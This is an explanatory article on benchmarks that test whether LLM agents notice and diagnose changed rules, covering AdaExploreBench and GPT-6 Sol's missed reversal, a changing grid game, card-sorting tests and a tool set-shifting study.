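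### Probes, batches and missing history

Before each batch, the agent may probe the rule by inventing up to 16 cases and seeing what each of the four actions would earn. It loses no points for probing. The agent then chooses actions for the real cases and learns what each choice earned.

After each batch, the harness deletes the cases and the agent's choices from the agent's history and keeps only their points. The agent can detect from a fall in points that something has changed, much as OTACON's change-point detector did from a lasting rise in surprise. To find out what changed, it needs its probes, which stay in the history.

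The three measurements combine according to one of four kinds of rule. Suppose that long labour hours favour strong action by 0.6, rising throughput counts against it by 0.4, and a long machine repair favours it by 0.2:

| Rule | How the measurements combine | Evidence for strong action |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A weighted sum, here with equal weights | 0.13 |
| Conjunctive | All conditions must hold, so the weakest decides | −0.4 |
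| Disjunctive | One condition is enough, so the strongest decides | 0.6 |
| Lexicographic | The first decisive measurement in a fixed order decides, here repair time | 0.2 |

The benchmark rescales this evidence so that, before the change, each action is best in about a quarter of cases. The agent knows the four kinds of rule but not which one applies. The kind stays the same throughout the episode.

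Under rules that aren't additive, changing a relevant measurement often doesn't change the result. For example, under the conjunctive rule in the table, cutting the labour-hours figure from 0.6 to 0.5 would leave the result at −0.4. An agent that tested the rule this way might wrongly conclude that labour hours were irrelevant.

### Scoring choices and diagnoses

Calibrated accuracy measures how good the agent's choices are. For each case, the benchmark places the points earned on a scale from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. If p is the agent's average on this scale and b is the average from choosing at random, then

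calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

In one case from the factory episode, resequencing would earn 0.50, keeping the current sequence 0.14, rerouting −0.33, and the remaining action −0.31. If this were the only case, resequencing would score 100%, keeping the current sequence 28%, and rerouting −66%. Choosing at random scores zero on average.

Change recognition measures whether the agent can say what changed. The agent has to name the relevant measurements and their directions just before the change and again at the end. The benchmark compares the differences between the two answers with the three true differences: one measurement removed, one added and one reversed.

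change recognition = 2 × correct differences / (differences reported + 3)

This score measures diagnosis, so an agent that notices its points falling but cannot work out why would get zero. No score in the benchmark measures noticing separately.

### How GPT-6 Sol missed a reversal

Wang and colleagues follow GPT-6 Sol through the factory episode. At first, more labour hours and a longer expected machine repair time called for stronger action, and a rising throughput trend called for weaker action. Sol identified all three correctly. After batch 7, forecast machine downtime replaced expected repair time, and a rising throughput trend called for stronger action instead of weaker.

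Sol then ran a well-designed experiment. It probed two cases that were identical except for the throughput trend:

| Throughput trend | Keep sequence | Resequence | Overtime | Reroute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.26 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| +1 | −0.30 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.33 |

Raising the trend made overtime more attractive and the two weaker actions less so, which means the direction had reversed. Probe results contain no random noise, so this one pair was enough to establish the reversal. But resequencing was the best action in both cases, so comparing only the best actions would have shown no difference. The effect was also small because Sol had moved the trend by just a sixteenth of its range.

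The next batch included an order on a line whose throughput was falling steeply (a trend of −10.63). The old rule called for strong action in that case. Sol rerouted the order and got −0.33, when resequencing would have earned 0.50. At the end of the episode, Sol named the new measurement but still gave the old direction for throughput. It reported two differences, both correct, and missed a third, so its change recognition for the episode would be 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 80%.

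### Results for eight models

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Replacements found | Reversals found | Different probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 73.6% | 27.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 21.5% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 49.2% | 19.6% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 31.7% | 6.0% | 42 |
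| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 14.7% | 2.0% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 21.1% | 2.4% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 5 |

The "replacements found" column counts the removed measurement and the added one separately.

Six of the models did clearly better than chance before the change. In the first batch after it, their calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points. They had five to seven batches to recover, but in the last two they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The loss could have been greater, but the benchmark selects later cases so that the best action changes in only about half of them, and an agent that had mastered the old rule and never updated would still get the other half right.

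In 36.3% of eligible episodes, agents described the rule exactly the same way before and after the change. GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6% of episodes and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 12.1%. Some of these agents may have noticed that their points had fallen but found no explanation.

Others probably could not tell what had changed because they had never fully learned the original rule. Before the change, Gemini named exactly the right three measurements in only 43.8% of episodes, and Sol in 38.3%. An agent that had overlooked a measurement could not report that the measurement had stopped mattering.

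### Why agents miss reversals

Across all eight models, agents found 33.5% of the removed and added measurements but only 10.8% of the reversals. They identified a full replacement while missing the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and did the opposite in 4.1%. Wang and colleagues point out that to report a reversal, an agent must get the direction right both before and after the change. They also suggest that agents find it easier to update which factors matter than to revise their beliefs about a factor they already use.

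Common sense may add to the difficulty of reversals. Under the benchmark's construction rules, each reversal starts from the measurement's ordinary direction, and each replacement must affect the decision in the same direction as the measurement it replaces. A model could often guess a replacement's direction from its name, but after a reversal the obvious guess is wrong. Three annotators who reviewed 40 episodes also found the reversals less plausible, rating them favourably 77.5% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the replacements.

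The prompt may also have steered agents away from reversals. It warns them that the rule may change and that different measurements may become relevant, but doesn't mention that a direction may reverse. It also tells them not to repeat a probe or use nearly identical cases. Yet repeating an old probe is the most direct way to check whether the rule has changed, and Sol got its evidence about throughput by comparing nearly identical cases. Within each model's episodes, change recognition tended to be better when agents repeated more probes (a correlation of 0.37), though agents may have repeated more because they already suspected a change.

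### Evidence that helps with choices but not with diagnosis

To find out what held agents back, Wang and colleagues ran three other versions of the test. One had no rule change. Another left past cases and choices in the agent's history. The last required agents to probe before every batch. Averages for the seven models that took all the versions, which don't include Gemini, are:

| Version | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Old probes repeated after the change |
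|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.7% | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| No rule change | 38.0% | – | – |
| Past cases left visible | 43.0% | 20.7% | 1.4 |
| Compulsory probing | 31.2% | 26.1% | 6.6 |

The paper's main text leaves out one weak model and reports accuracy gains of 6.2 and 9.4 points and a loss of 2.0 points.

Removing the rule change raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 14.7 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.6. Wang and colleagues think Sol was already scoring nearly as well as it could with a fixed rule. But Sol's scores fell after a change and stayed lower, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation unless its accuracy also fell late in the unchanged episodes.

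Six of the seven models were more accurate when past cases stayed visible. The standard harness deletes these cases, but they are the agent's own, so showing them doesn't give it outside hints. An ordinary harness would probably keep them, which means the standard scores may understate how well these models would do in practice. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also depended on what its harness preserved.

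The extra evidence made agents better at choosing actions but no better at describing the change. They repeated old probes about a third as often, possibly because they treated the information they had as sufficient. But many cases in their history predated the change and supported the old rule. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell by 3.9 points and its rate of recognizing the change fell from 25.9% to 13.9%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to reliance on outdated evidence.

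Compulsory probing had nearly the opposite effect. It raised change recognition slightly on average but did not raise accuracy, and Sol's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents' difficulty is choosing informative probes, though they did not measure this directly.

Giving an agent a store of past examples may therefore improve its decisions but also make it less likely to check whether the examples still apply. People could mark which examples predate a change, but then the agent would not have noticed the change unaided.

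AdaExploreBench is simpler than most real work. Each rule has three relevant measurements, and each change consists of one replacement and one reversal within the same kind of rule. Agents know that the rule may change and that it can do so only between batches. No people took the test, so we don't know how 67.3% compares with human performance. Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or any Anthropic model, so we can't tell from these results what the strongest systems can do. They also made 1,000 similar episodes for training, and a model trained on those would face a familiar kind of change.

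### A grid with many changes at once

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested agents in a game where many things go wrong at once. The agent moves around a square grid, collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, some of what it sees is wrong, and its moves sometimes fail. It can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden cells.

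The grid also changes during play. Hazards spread, and every 25 steps the "weather" may alter how reliable actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps the game moves the agent to another cell. At step 100, the agent's own abilities change, for example by making its moves fail more often. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid, with these success rates:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
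|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with the size of the grid. But with 50 games, chance can easily shift a success rate near 50% by up to 14 points in either direction. The differences between the two Gemini models are small enough to be due to chance.

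It is hard to tell how much the changes contributed to the failures, because the main results include no games without changes. Even a perfect player might lose some games, because by default only two fragments are on the grid at the start. The agent may have to get the third by experimenting with one of two special tiles, and each produces a fragment at most half the time. The change in the agent's abilities probably affected few of the wins, since successful games, apart from Qwen3's single win, averaged 23 to 85 steps, depending on the model and grid.

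The game also helps the agent notice changes. The prompt states that the environment can shift, and a log of recent events records when it does, so the agent mainly has to work out what the shift has changed.

In a further experiment, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one difficulty at a time. GPT-5.2 won nearly all its games when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because the moves showed it more of the grid, though such disruptions can ruin another agent's plan. However, each of these results comes from only five games, and an agent that normally wins half its games has a 19% chance of winning at least four of five.

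### Card sorting and switching after a failure

Psychologists have long tested people on rules that change without notice. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave versions of this test to ten models and 11 people. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row, and the score for each rule was five divided by the number of attempts needed. People averaged 0.782 when they couldn't see their earlier moves and 0.838 when they could, as the models always could. The best models matched or beat people when the cards were described in text. When the cards were shown as pictures, weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right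 rule, either by drifting away from it or by returning to a rule they had already seen fail.

Models have improved on this kind of test since *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), which found that every model it tested was substantially less accurate than people, even though its instructions said the rule would change.

A player can score high without much diagnosis. Suppose a player keeps using a rule until it fails and then tries another that the feedback hasn't ruled out. With three possible rules, and cards that never match in two ways at once, this player would average about 0.79, close to the human score.

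Reversal-learning tasks can be simpler still. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) tested 32 people and three macaques on a task in which one of two options always earned a reward and the other never did, until the two swapped. People switched after 96.2% of unrewarded choices, and the macaques after 70.7%. People usually needed only one error, because one missing reward proved that the options had swapped.

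A single error is weaker evidence of a rule change when rewards are unreliable. If the better option is rewarded 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, each unrewarded choice of the better option multiplies the odds that the two have swapped by only four. If those odds start at 1 to 50, a swap becomes more likely than not only after three unrewarded choices in a row. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used these reward rates to test Centaur, a model of human choices. After the swap, Centaur turned away from the formerly better option only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all.

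Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted card sorting to agents that use software tools. An agent scheduling meetings had three groups of equivalent tools, only one of which worked at any time. The group that worked could change without notice at certain points in a run. In runs where it stayed the same at the second of these points, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 94% of its turns. The model completed 75% if an earlier group started working again and 66% if the new group had never worked before.

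GPT-5.5 completed at least 87% of its turns in all three conditions, mostly by calling several groups at once. This gave it a low score on Ye's main measure, which is high only if an agent sends nearly all its calls to the working group. It scored 0.28 when the working group stayed the same at that point, so a low score doesn't by itself show a failure to adapt. It scored 0.27 when an earlier group started working again, but only 0.14 when a group that had never worked before took over.

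Ye then told the agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. Ye did not say when the tools would change, so the agents still had to notice each failure themselves. On the main measure, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74, while two weaker models hardly improved. The stronger models could follow a good rule for switching but had not consistently used one unprompted.

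The same advice would be less useful in AdaExploreBench. With three groups of tools, a failure rules out one group and leaves two to try. But when Sol lost points in AdaExploreBench by rerouting an order, the loss showed only that rerouting was wrong for that order, not which measurement had changed or how.
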